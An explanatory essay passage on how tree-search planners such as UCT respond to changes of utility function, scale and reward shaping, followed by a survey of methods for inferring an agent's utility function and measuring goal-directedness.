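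*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows how long convergence can take. In its example, an agent chooses at each step whether to stay on a chain or leave it. If the chain has 32 steps, the reward for leaving is 31/32 at the first step, 30/32 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. An agent that stays to the end gets a reward of 1.

At the root, leaving gives an average reward of 31/32, and everything the program has found by staying gives 30/32 or less, so it stays only when the bonus for the less-tried action outweighs the difference. The same problem recurs at the next step, where leaving gives 30/32 and the known alternatives give 29/32 or less. Each node needs many visits before the next one gets a few.

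Coquelin and Munos calculated a minimum number of rounds for both the usual UCB1 bonus and a larger one. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the proof. For the larger bonus, its formula gives at least 2^1024 rounds for a chain of 32 steps, a number with 309 digits. A full tree of that depth has only about 4.3 billion leaves, so a program could check them all in far less time. Apart from a constant factor, this larger bonus is the one for which Shah and colleagues proved convergence. The minimum is even higher for the UCB1 bonus, and for the selection formula of AlphaGo and AlphaZero if the network gives both actions equal weight.

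Suppose a user changes the final reward from 1 to 0, so that staying to the end goes from being the best plan to one of the worst. UCT will behave identically under both functions until it first reaches the end of the chain, so no feasible swap test could distinguish the two functions. UCT does maximise the original function in the limit, but this doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

The loss in this example is small, since the program gets 31/32 instead of 1. The example is also artificial. In a deterministic problem, a program could avoid visiting the same final state twice, and the lower limit would no longer apply. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that such worst-case results do not explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of rounds. Kocsis and Szepesvári's experiments were much more favourable. In random game trees, the number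 of rounds UCT needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of leaves, much as it does with alpha-beta pruning, the standard way to speed up minimax.

### When more search makes the choice worse

The improvement reading applies at every budget, so it avoids the main weakness of the limit reading. It also matches common experience. Deeper search, for example, was a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. But in the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found lookahead pathology in artificial board games, where minimax chose worse moves when it searched deeper.

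Suppose a program has to choose between a winning move and a losing one, using a heuristic that labels each position as won or lost with a 10% chance of error each time. If the program labels the positions immediately after the two moves and guesses when the labels are equal, it picks the winning move 90% of the time.

If the program looks one move further, with two replies to each move, it picks the winning move only 86% of the time. After the winning move, both replies leave the player winning, but minimax rates the move as losing if either reply is mislabelled, which has a chance of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. After the losing move, only one of the replies wins for the opponent. Minimax rates this move as winning if that reply is mislabelled and the other is labelled correctly, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.

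If both replies to the losing move had won for the opponent, minimax would have missed the danger only by mislabelling both. The chance of that is 1%, and the program would be back at 90%. This is the effect of local similarity, the tendency of neighbouring positions to have the same value. Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that pathology is worst in games with many moves per turn, little local similarity and a heuristic with few distinct values. They found it in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

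In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether UCT has the same problem. In their artificial games, a player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each other move loses it with probability γ, the critical rate, which ranges from 0, where no move is a mistake, to 1, where only one move keeps the win.

The experiments ran UCT on 500 generated games of depth 50 for each setting, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 rounds. At γ = 1, larger budgets led to worse decisions for every exploration constant, number of moves per turn and heuristic tested. At γ = 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per turn and large exploration constants, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax was also susceptible, particularly when γ was about 0.7 or higher.

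For γ = 1, Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that UCT can be pathological even if its heuristic labels every position correctly, because UCT averages the values of the positions below a move. The table shows the share of won positions below each move when each turn offers a choice of two moves.

| Moves played since | Below the winning move | Below the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
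| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

A program that explores evenly adds more and more positions from the lower rows, so the two averages converge until the program can hardly distinguish the moves. To force such even exploration, the proof needs an exploration constant of about 8,500 for a budget of 1,000 rounds, where 1.4 is typical. In the experiments, pathology appeared at much lower values.

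It is unclear how often this matters outside artificial games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used the chess program Stockfish to judge positions, and estimated that 40% to 50% of those they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. They did not test whether UCT plays chess worse when given more time, and UCT showed few signs of pathology in the older artificial games. They recommend that users plot decision quality against search budget before relying on UCT.

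The games are finite, so UCT with a fixed exploration constant should eventually find the best move. It can therefore satisfy the limit reading even if its choices get worse as the search budget grows, across every budget a user can run in practice. This can happen with the right objective and a correct model of the game, so a failure of the improvement reading is poor evidence that a program has some other utility function. The failure does weaken the link between U and the program's behaviour, because the closer the choices get to random guessing, the less difference it makes which utility function the program is given.

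### The best program for a given machine

The limit and improvement readings both vary the amount of computation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, instead hold the machine fixed and vary the program. They call a program calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that was best when it started. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It would lose on time in a tournament, so its actual behaviour is bad even by its own utility function.

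Their alternative is bounded optimality. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility that program l achieves on machine M in a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l with the highest V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run

The standard is feasible by definition. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs. Some play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian admit they can't say which.

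They can identify the best program in simpler cases, such as a machine that sorts letters. One of their examples has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs only the 5-second procedure. The 7-second procedure would make better decisions, but it never finishes in time. With 8 seconds between letters, it becomes the best choice.

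For harder problems, Russell and Subramanian propose a weaker standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on sufficiently complex problems, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine.

Bounded optimality is a demanding reading of "maximises U". Almost no working program for a game like chess is likely to be the best of all those its computer could run, and nobody could check whether it was. Bounded optimality also doesn't require the program to have a utility slot. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem, external to the agent, and state that the agent need not represent it. For the walker with the umbrella, for example, the one-line program that returns "take" could be bounded-optimal if it always rains and the machine is very slow.

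The best program for U may even use a different function as its objective. The simulated bird in the previous experiments ate far more worms when its reward also favoured actions it had not taken recently. If the bird's computer could run only that planner, with one reward or the other, the program with the altered reward would be bounded-optimal for eating worms. Bounded optimality therefore describes how well a designer has chosen a program for U, but does not specify what that program computes.

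### Serving U better than another setting does

Of the four readings, only the own-setting reading depends on the utility slot. It compares the planner with itself, so a tester doesn't need to know the optimum or search through other programs. It also applies at the planner's actual budget, as in MiniDungeons 2, where each of the five time budgets had its own cross-score table.

Poor planners can satisfy it, but some planners that converge to the optimum do not. In the chain of 32 steps, let U be the original payments and let U′ give 1 for staying to the end and 0 for everything else. With U as its objective, UCT leaves at once and gets 31/32. With U′, every outcome it finds at first gives 0, so it divides its visits evenly between the two actions at each node. It reaches the end of the chain after about 4.3 billion rounds, which is feasible on a computer, and from then on staying has the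 higher average. Staying to the end is worth 1 under U, so the user gets more of U by giving the planner U′, which leaves out the payments that mislead the search.

U and U′ express different preferences, although they agree about the best outcome. But even when two functions express the same preferences, UCT often behaves differently under each, whereas a perfect planner behaves the same under both as long as it breaks ties in the same way.

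### Multiplying the utility function by 100

Suppose UCT has tried two actions at a node, the first 80 times with an average of 0.6 and the second 20 times with an average of 0.5. UCB1 adds a bonus of 1.414 × √(ln 100 / tries) to each average. A user then multiplies the utility function by 100, which leaves every preference unchanged.

| Utility function | First action | Second action | Next choice |
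|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94 | 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18 | Second |
| 100 × U | 60 + 0.34 = 60.3 | 50 + 0.68 = 50.7 | First |

The averages have grown while the bonuses have stayed the same. If the averages stay as they are, the program will not return to the second action until about round e^1000, a number with 435 digits. So if the second action is better and was merely unlucky in its first 20 tries, the program will in practice never correct its estimate.

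Shrinking the utilities has the opposite effect. With U divided by 100, the averages are 0.006 and 0.005, and the bonuses almost entirely determine the search's choices. Dividing the utilities by 10,000 in Nguyen and Ramanujan's unforgiving games would have the same effect as using an exploration constant of about 14,000, which is enough for a search of 1,000 rounds to meet the condition of their theorem. In the chain, by contrast, replacing utilities of 31/32, 30/32, 29/32 and so on with 31, 30, 29 and so on raises the proven minimum number of rounds from a 309-digit number to one with more than 300 million digits.

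Adding a constant to the utility of every complete history makes no difference here, because the constant cancels when UCB1 compares two actions. Adding it to the reward of each step is also harmless if all histories have the same length. If their lengths differ, a positive constant favours longer histories and a negative constant favours shorter ones.

*Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* (Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn, 2025) measured how much scale matters in practice by testing 12 ways of setting the exploration constant on 17 single-player planning problems and 11 two-player games, including chess, Othello and Connect 4. The two-player games all score a loss as −1 and a win as 1, while scores in the single-player problems have up to four digits. UCT ran 100, 500 or 2,500 rounds per decision, and each result averages at least 2,000 runs.

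They recommend setting the constant to 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimated values of all the actions in the search tree. If a user multiplies U by 100, σ also grows 100-fold. In the example above, if the tree contained only those two actions, σ would be 0.05 and the constant 0.1. The totals would be about 0.62 and 0.55 under U, and 62 and 55 under 100 × U, so the program would choose the first action either way.

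With one setting for all problems, this rule scored 40% higher on average than the best fixed constant, which was 16. Some of the results at 2,500 rounds were as follows:

| Problem | Fixed constant of 16 | Constant of 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Connect 4 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Skills Teaching | −84.15 | 70.82 |
| Triangle Tireworld | 34.42 | 82.59 |
| Traffic | −12.72 | −12.86 |

When Schmöcker and colleagues tuned both methods separately for each problem and budget, the advantage fell to 4%. Most of the difference therefore came from using one fixed constant on problems with different scales. The new rule kept a small lead in the two-player games, which all use the same scale, so it has another benefit. Schmöcker and colleagues think the spread of values may indicate how much exploration a problem needs.

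Multiplying the rewards by a number has the same effect on UCT as dividing the exploration constant by it. With a constant tuned for chess, fixed-constant UCT scored 0.99 at 2,500 rounds. A user whose chess program had an unchangeable constant of 16 could therefore raise its score from 0.71 to 0.99 by multiplying the reward for winning by the right number. This means that U would do worse than a multiple of itself on the own-setting test.

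A more detailed correction adjusts each action's bonus separately. Wissow and Asai (2023), in *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning*, note that UCB1 assumes all actions at a node have the same known range of rewards. Classical planners that use heuristic estimates as rewards have no such range, and the estimates can vary far more below one action than below another. Wissow and Asai therefore multiply each action's bonus by the standard deviation of the estimates below it. Their planner outperformed greedy best-first search, the traditional method for finding a plan quickly, and versions of Monte Carlo tree search with other bonuses.

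These rules make the planner's behaviour independent of the unit of utility, but they make the size of the bonus depend on the other options. Under the 2σ rule, one disastrous action elsewhere in the tree raises σ and so increases exploration everywhere. Two users who agree about every outcome the agent is likely to reach can still get different behaviour if they disagree about how bad the disaster would be.

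### Reward shaping and the edge of the search

Another change that leaves a perfect planner's behaviour alone is potential-based reward shaping. Programmers use it to give a learning agent extra rewards for progress. They assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward relative to one a step earlier. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits the central theorem to Ng and colleagues, who proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the process goes on forever or ends in a state that the agent never leaves.

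The proof is mostly a matter of adding up. Over H steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is therefore

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as H grows. The second term is the same whatever the agent does from its starting state. Shaping therefore only subtracts a constant from the utility of each complete history, which is a positive affine transformation.

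*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that practical algorithms must stop after a finite number of steps. The term γ^H Φ(s_H) then remains, and it depends on where the agent ends up. A depth-limited search adds this term to the value of every position where it stops.

Suppose an agent can take 4 coins now or wait for a payment at the next step, with no discounting. The waiting state has a potential of 10, and every other state has 0. The table gives the value of taking, then the value of waiting.

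| Payment for waiting | Search depth | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 coins | 1 | 4 and 0: take | 4 and 10: wait |
| 10 coins | 2 | 4 and 10: wait | 4 and 10: wait |
| 2 coins | 1 | 4 and 0: take | 4 and 10: wait |
| 2 coins | 2 | 4 and 2: take | 4 and 2: take |

A depth-2 search covers the whole problem, so shaping does not change its decision. At depth 1, shaping changes the decision for the better if the payment is 10 coins and for the worse if it is 2. The potential has the same effect as a heuristic that assigns the waiting state a value of 10. When the payment is 10 coins, the depth-1 planner collects all 10 with the shaped function and only 4 with the original, although both functions rank all complete histories identically.

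Some researchers use this effect deliberately. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues add potentials to improve planning for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, without searching further ahead. Rewards with the same optimal policies can require different planning depths, and *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) looks for a potential that keeps the required depth low. If the potential of each state equals the best total reward still available from it, one step of lookahead is enough. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) find that changing the reward is a more general method than adding a heuristic at the edge of the search.

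Learning programs are sensitive to differences that are irrelevant under the theorem. Adding 100 to every potential changes the reward for each step by (γ − 1) × 100, which is −1 if γ is 0.99. In an endless process, this can't affect which policy is best. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which such a shift made shaping work measurably better for agents trained with neural networks.

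*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes how setting the potential to zero at the last step restores the guarantee for tasks of fixed length. A depth-limited planner could do the same wherever its search stops. In the example, waiting would then be worth 0 at depth 1, as it was without shaping, so the planner would take the 4 coins with either utility function. The two equivalent functions would again produce the same behaviour, but the planner would lose the 10 coins that shaping had helped it find.

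## Attributing a utility function to an agent whose program is unknown

Anyone who runs A* or Monte Carlo tree search can look up the utility function the program was given, but an observer of a person, an animal or a trained network usually has only its behaviour as evidence. A natural strategy is to model the agent as a planner p with a utility function U, and to look for a pair whose output p(U) matches the agent's behaviour. Machine-learning researchers call the search for U inverse reinforcement learning. They usually fix p in advance, for example by assuming that the agent nearly always takes the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer could infer both p and U.

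Suppose the agent in the coins-and-minutes example chooses L and always takes the richer leaf. It may be expectimax with the number of coins as its objective. It may also be the negative of expectimax, which minimises the expected value of its objective, with minus the number of minutes as that objective. This second program takes as much time as possible. The richer leaf is the slower one in every state, and L takes longer than R, so both pairs of program and objective produce the same action everywhere.

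### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For example, p can be the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever reward function it receives. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

This matters to anyone building an assistant to serve the agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the actual one. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the assistant must press one of two buttons for a person who may value each at anything from −1 to 1. If it presses A, and the person values A at −1 and B at 1, its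 regret is 2. Choosing at random limits the expected regret to 1, and no method can guarantee less.

Some ambiguities, such as the choice of unit and zero point, are less serious. If the agent always acts optimally, observing it in enough different environments can resolve most of the ambiguity that remains after observing it in one. But if the agent may be irrational in an unknown way, observing it in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

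### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here:

1. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.
2. Any pair that fits the policy π gives a short recipe for π, which is to run the planner on the reward function. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
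3. A few lines of code turn π into a degenerate pair, such as the indifferent planner with a reward of 0.
4. Such a pair is only slightly more complex than π, so it is among the simplest pairs that fit.
5. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Adding them takes very little code, so a pair with the opposite reward function is about as simple as the intended one.
6. The pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also contains information about which actions are mistakes.
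7. A preference for simplicity therefore favours a degenerate pair over the reasonable one, and can't distinguish the intended reward function from its opposite.

Steps 2 to 5 are theorems about any programming language in which the conversions are short. But two pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, and the minus signs take 10 bits, the pair without them is about 1,000 times more probable. An observer could use this difference to infer the right sign, but only if the language suits the agent. In a language whose basic operation is to minimise, as in many route planners, the other pair would need the extra bits and so be less probable.

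Step 6 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence from psychology. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable account of these people has to classify this effect as a bias and give its size, which differed between chocolate and wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person can change theirs after hearing an argument.

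One critic replied that the policy is complex too, so the reasonable pair could be very long and still be the shortest recipe for the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. The critic compared this with physics, where one could pair an empty initial state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. The existence of this useless theory doesn't show that the real laws are more complex. Armstrong answered that a couple of bits would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but others almost as bad would replace them. The critic's point also doesn't affect step 5.

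The critic's argument is stronger for a chess program than for a person. The shortest description of a strong program's moves may well consist of the rules, a search procedure and a function that rewards winning. If so, the simplest version of the indifferent planner contains all three, and only the reward of 0 paired with it is misleading. An observer who found this description would have found the right utility function, but the measure of simplicity would not identify it as the agent's goal.

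### What the observer knows

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. This strengthens their conclusion, because further observation could not help. Real observers know less, so they also have to predict what the agent will do next. Simplicity still helps with prediction, as one reader of the critic's reply pointed out. The observer needs to separate the planner from the reward function only to say which actions were mistakes or to give the agent's goal to a better planner.

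The simplicity argument still fails if we count computing time as well as program length. The greedy planner with a list of approved actions runs π once for every available action, but a planner that recognises such a list can run π just once, as the indifferent planner already does. Another suggestion is to require that the planner and the reward function be equally complex, but someone could get round this by dividing the situations into two groups and using a different degenerate pair in each.

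The observer in these theorems has no access to the agent's program. *Learning human preferences* calls this black-box knowledge, which means knowing only the agent's full map from inputs to outputs. White-box knowledge also includes the agent's internal parts, and structured white-box knowledge adds labels for what those parts do, such as "beliefs" or "preferences".

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what the labels add. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money or want to flatter Bob by letting him win.

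| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| Her program estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
| It calls if this chance is | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

Both programs call in this hand. An experimenter able to set the estimate to 0.9 could tell them apart, because the first would still call and the second would fold. Neither program has a utility slot, since its goal is expressed only in the direction of the comparison. If a program does have one, an experimenter could insert known utility functions and observe how its behaviour changes. An indifferent planner would behave the same way with every function, and a reversed one would do the opposite of what each function rewards. The experimenter would then know p and could read the original U.

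In both experiments, the experimenter must find the right part of the program. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a variable labelled as a probability of winning may represent something else, and a brain or a trained network has no variable names.

### What an observer can recover by assuming a planner

An observer who assumes a particular planner can rule out many reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under three common assumptions. The first is that the agent is optimal. The second is that it is Boltzmann-rational, taking each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The third, maximal causal entropy, is similar but accounts for the agent's own later mistakes.

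In the coins-and-minutes example, suppose the observer knows that the agent's utility function is coins − k × minutes, with k ≥ 0. The agent's choices then narrow k only to a range, and the range depends on what the observer knows about those choices. If an optimal agent would take the richer leaf in all three later states, k must be below 0.4, because at s3 the agent would spend five extra minutes to gain two more coins. An observer who sees only actual journeys never sees the agent at s3, and can conclude only that k is below 8/15, or about 0.53.

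A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more, because it makes mistakes more often when the options are close in value. Suppose it takes the richer leaf 73.1% of the time at s3 and 94.3% of the time at s2. The logarithms of the odds are 1 and 2.8, which gives two equations:

- β(2 − 5k) = 1
- β(4 − 6k) = 2.8

The only solution is k = 0.2 and β = 1, so the observer can infer from the agent's mistakes exactly how it weighs minutes against coins.

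This precision depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes. Suppose the agent cares only about coins but chooses wrongly 10% of the time in every state, however much is at stake. An observer who applies the Boltzmann equations to s2 and s3 would get k = 2 and a negative β, and would conclude that the agent likes wasting time and dislikes coins. The observer could detect a problem using data from s1, where the fitted model predicts that the agent takes the richer leaf 75% of the time, but the agent takes it 90% of the time.

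Researchers call such a wrong assumption misspecification. Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions on how far an agent may depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong. They expect some misspecification in almost every application to people, because avoiding it would require a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions in fields such as psychology and artificial intelligence. For example, people discount future rewards differently from the standard models, and many are averse to risk. In earlier experiments, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduced them.

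### Agents and devices

An observer can also ask whether it makes sense to attribute a utility function to a system at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explaining a system as a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, with explaining it as an agent, which plans towards a goal. The comparison is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a supposed wish to reach the ground, while a thermostat is a borderline case.

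They give each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

The test uses a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, each move depends on what is in front of it and its last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons but makes a mistake at each step with an unknown probability ε. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability of each path under each explanation, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

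| Behaviour | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The odds in favour of an agent are more than 900 to 1 for the direct path. They are even higher for the wasteful path, because a simple reactive rule would rarely reach that balloon. The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device, but neither the device nor the agent explanation fits it well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, better than both.

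Orseau and colleagues also tested a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent explanation scored 92.1 if the goal had to stay the same, worse than the device explanation's 64.5. Its score improved to 30.3 when they allowed the goal to change occasionally.

The triviality argument doesn't apply to the experiment, because the experiment allows only four utility functions, one for each balloon. The general version of the method allows every computable utility function but halves a function's weight for each bit of its length, so a function that lists a system's every move gets little weight. However, this version limits how strongly the evidence can favour calling a system an agent. Some program contains a planner and can run it on any goal, so every agent can also be described as a device, and the second description is longer by a fixed number of bits. If this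 number were 10, the odds that a system is an agent rather than a device could never exceed about 1,000 to 1.

Counting computing time weakens this effect, because the device explanation is then penalised for the time spent planning. But Orseau and colleagues note that everything may then look like an agent, since the agent explanation is not penalised for planning. To compensate, they suggest increasing the penalty on long utility functions, for example by doubling the length in the exponent. Whether a borderline system counts as an agent can therefore depend on how the observer sets the penalties.

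The method doesn't require the system to search. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without tree search, and Orseau and colleagues think the goal of winning describes the network far more simply than its list of weights does. The network would count as an agent even though nobody could give it a new objective without retraining it.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes comparing the agent's policy with other policies that do equally well. For a positive number g, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a set of initial beliefs ζ with the following property. Every policy π′ that has at least as high an expected utility as π, when measured by U and ζ, satisfies

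C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

C is a measure of complexity that can include computing time and memory as well as program length. The terms work as follows:

- C(π′) is the complexity of a rival that does as well as π. If a cheap rival exists, g must be small, so the definition gives no credit for reaching an easy goal.
- C(U) penalises contrived utility functions.
- D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs ζ are from a standard prior ζ₀ that favours simple environments. It penalises contrived beliefs, such as the belief that any departure from π leads to disaster.

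Suppose the complexity is 200 for U, 100 for the beliefs, and 1,000 for the simplest policy that does as well as π. Then g can be as high as 700. If a policy with a complexity of 320 could do as well, g could be at most 20.

For the function that scores 1 for following π and 0 for anything else, C(U) is about as large as C(π). Since π is one of the policies that do as well as π, the inequality allows g to be no more than about zero. A constant function is simple, but every policy does equally well by it, including one that does nothing. If π is good at maximising U, −U fails for a similar reason, because almost any policy does better than π by −U.

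Computing time matters for real programs. A few lines of code could play chess perfectly by searching every possible game, so if the measure counted only length, every chess player would have a very simple program that plays at least as well. If the measure also counts computing time, that program becomes very complex. Kosoy also gives a version based on length alone, in which g can be infinite only for a policy that no computer can run.

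The definition requires only that a suitable pair of U and ζ exist, and there may be several such pairs. Kosoy conjectured that for policies with enough goal-directed intelligence, the best policy for one suitable pair would also be nearly best for any other. Kosoy later said the formal statement was probably false but another version might work. Calculating g for a given policy is also an open problem.

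### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that researchers can calculate, at least for small problems. They ask how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues U than by guessing at random. For each level of expected utility, they take the most random policy that reaches it, because this adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. These policies have a form like the Boltzmann-rational one, with a parameter β for skill. If π_β is the policy for a given β, and n is the number of actions available at a decision, then

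MEG(π) = the maximum over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse gets 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 otherwise. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction uses β = ln 2, which also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The score is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

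| Mouse's behaviour | Average utility | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 1 | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | −1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help to predict it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could multiply the score by −1 when the agent does worse than random. Multiplying U by 100 doesn't change the score, because the best β shrinks by the same factor.

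If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the measure is the highest score across a class of candidate functions. If this class included functions of the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, and the triviality argument would apply again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over variables outside the agent, such as the state of the world. They say that a language model's text output would be a poor choice of variable.

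The measure was tested on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score fell towards 0 as a good policy became more random. It also fell when a larger target area made the goal easier, because success was then weaker evidence of deliberate effort. When the utility function was unknown, the score stayed high even with the larger target, since the agent always went to the nearest part of it and so seemed to be aiming for those squares alone.

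A theorem in the same paper implies a second way the measure can pick out the wrong goal. If an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. For example, an agent that cares only about next week must also appear to care about tomorrow. We can therefore use the measure to detect a goal without knowing the agent's distant plans, but we can't use it to tell whether the agent wants something for its own sake.

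The score also depends on the situations the agent happens to meet. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the world and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from accidental ones. *Discovering Agents* defines agents by how they respond to such changes. An agent would adapt if its actions affected the world differently, whereas a rock that happens to be the ideal size to reduce the flow through a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

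### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern odd cases. They say that a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese if there is no cheese in the grid, because every strategy is then equally good. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

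MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 in both cases because, as they proved, no policy can score above 0 for a utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that 0 is then also the highest possible score. That is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, since a mouse in a grid without cheese may want cheese very much even though its movements there can't show it.

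The objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by offering a different cheese or feeding the mouse first, as in the devaluation experiments with rats. But every experiment leaves some finer distinction untested. The observer has to choose a list of variables, and the measure's result holds only for that list.

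Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each respond to the other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, so the other has to work out how the first thinks. The diagrams behind the measure assume a single agent. Extensions for several agents exist, but the calculations grow exponentially. An observer can treat the second mouse as part of the environment if its habits are fixed, but not if it adapts to the first.

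Looking inside the agent has problems too, according to Rajcic and Søgaard. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a mouse that finds cheese may represent the cheese only as something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance.

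This experiment is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a network. It used raw weights, whereas the researchers who redirected the maze-solving network did so by changing its activity. It also required a single classifier to work on many separately trained networks. The failure suggests that a universal goal detector would be hard to build, but an observer who wants to understand one particular agent doesn't need one.

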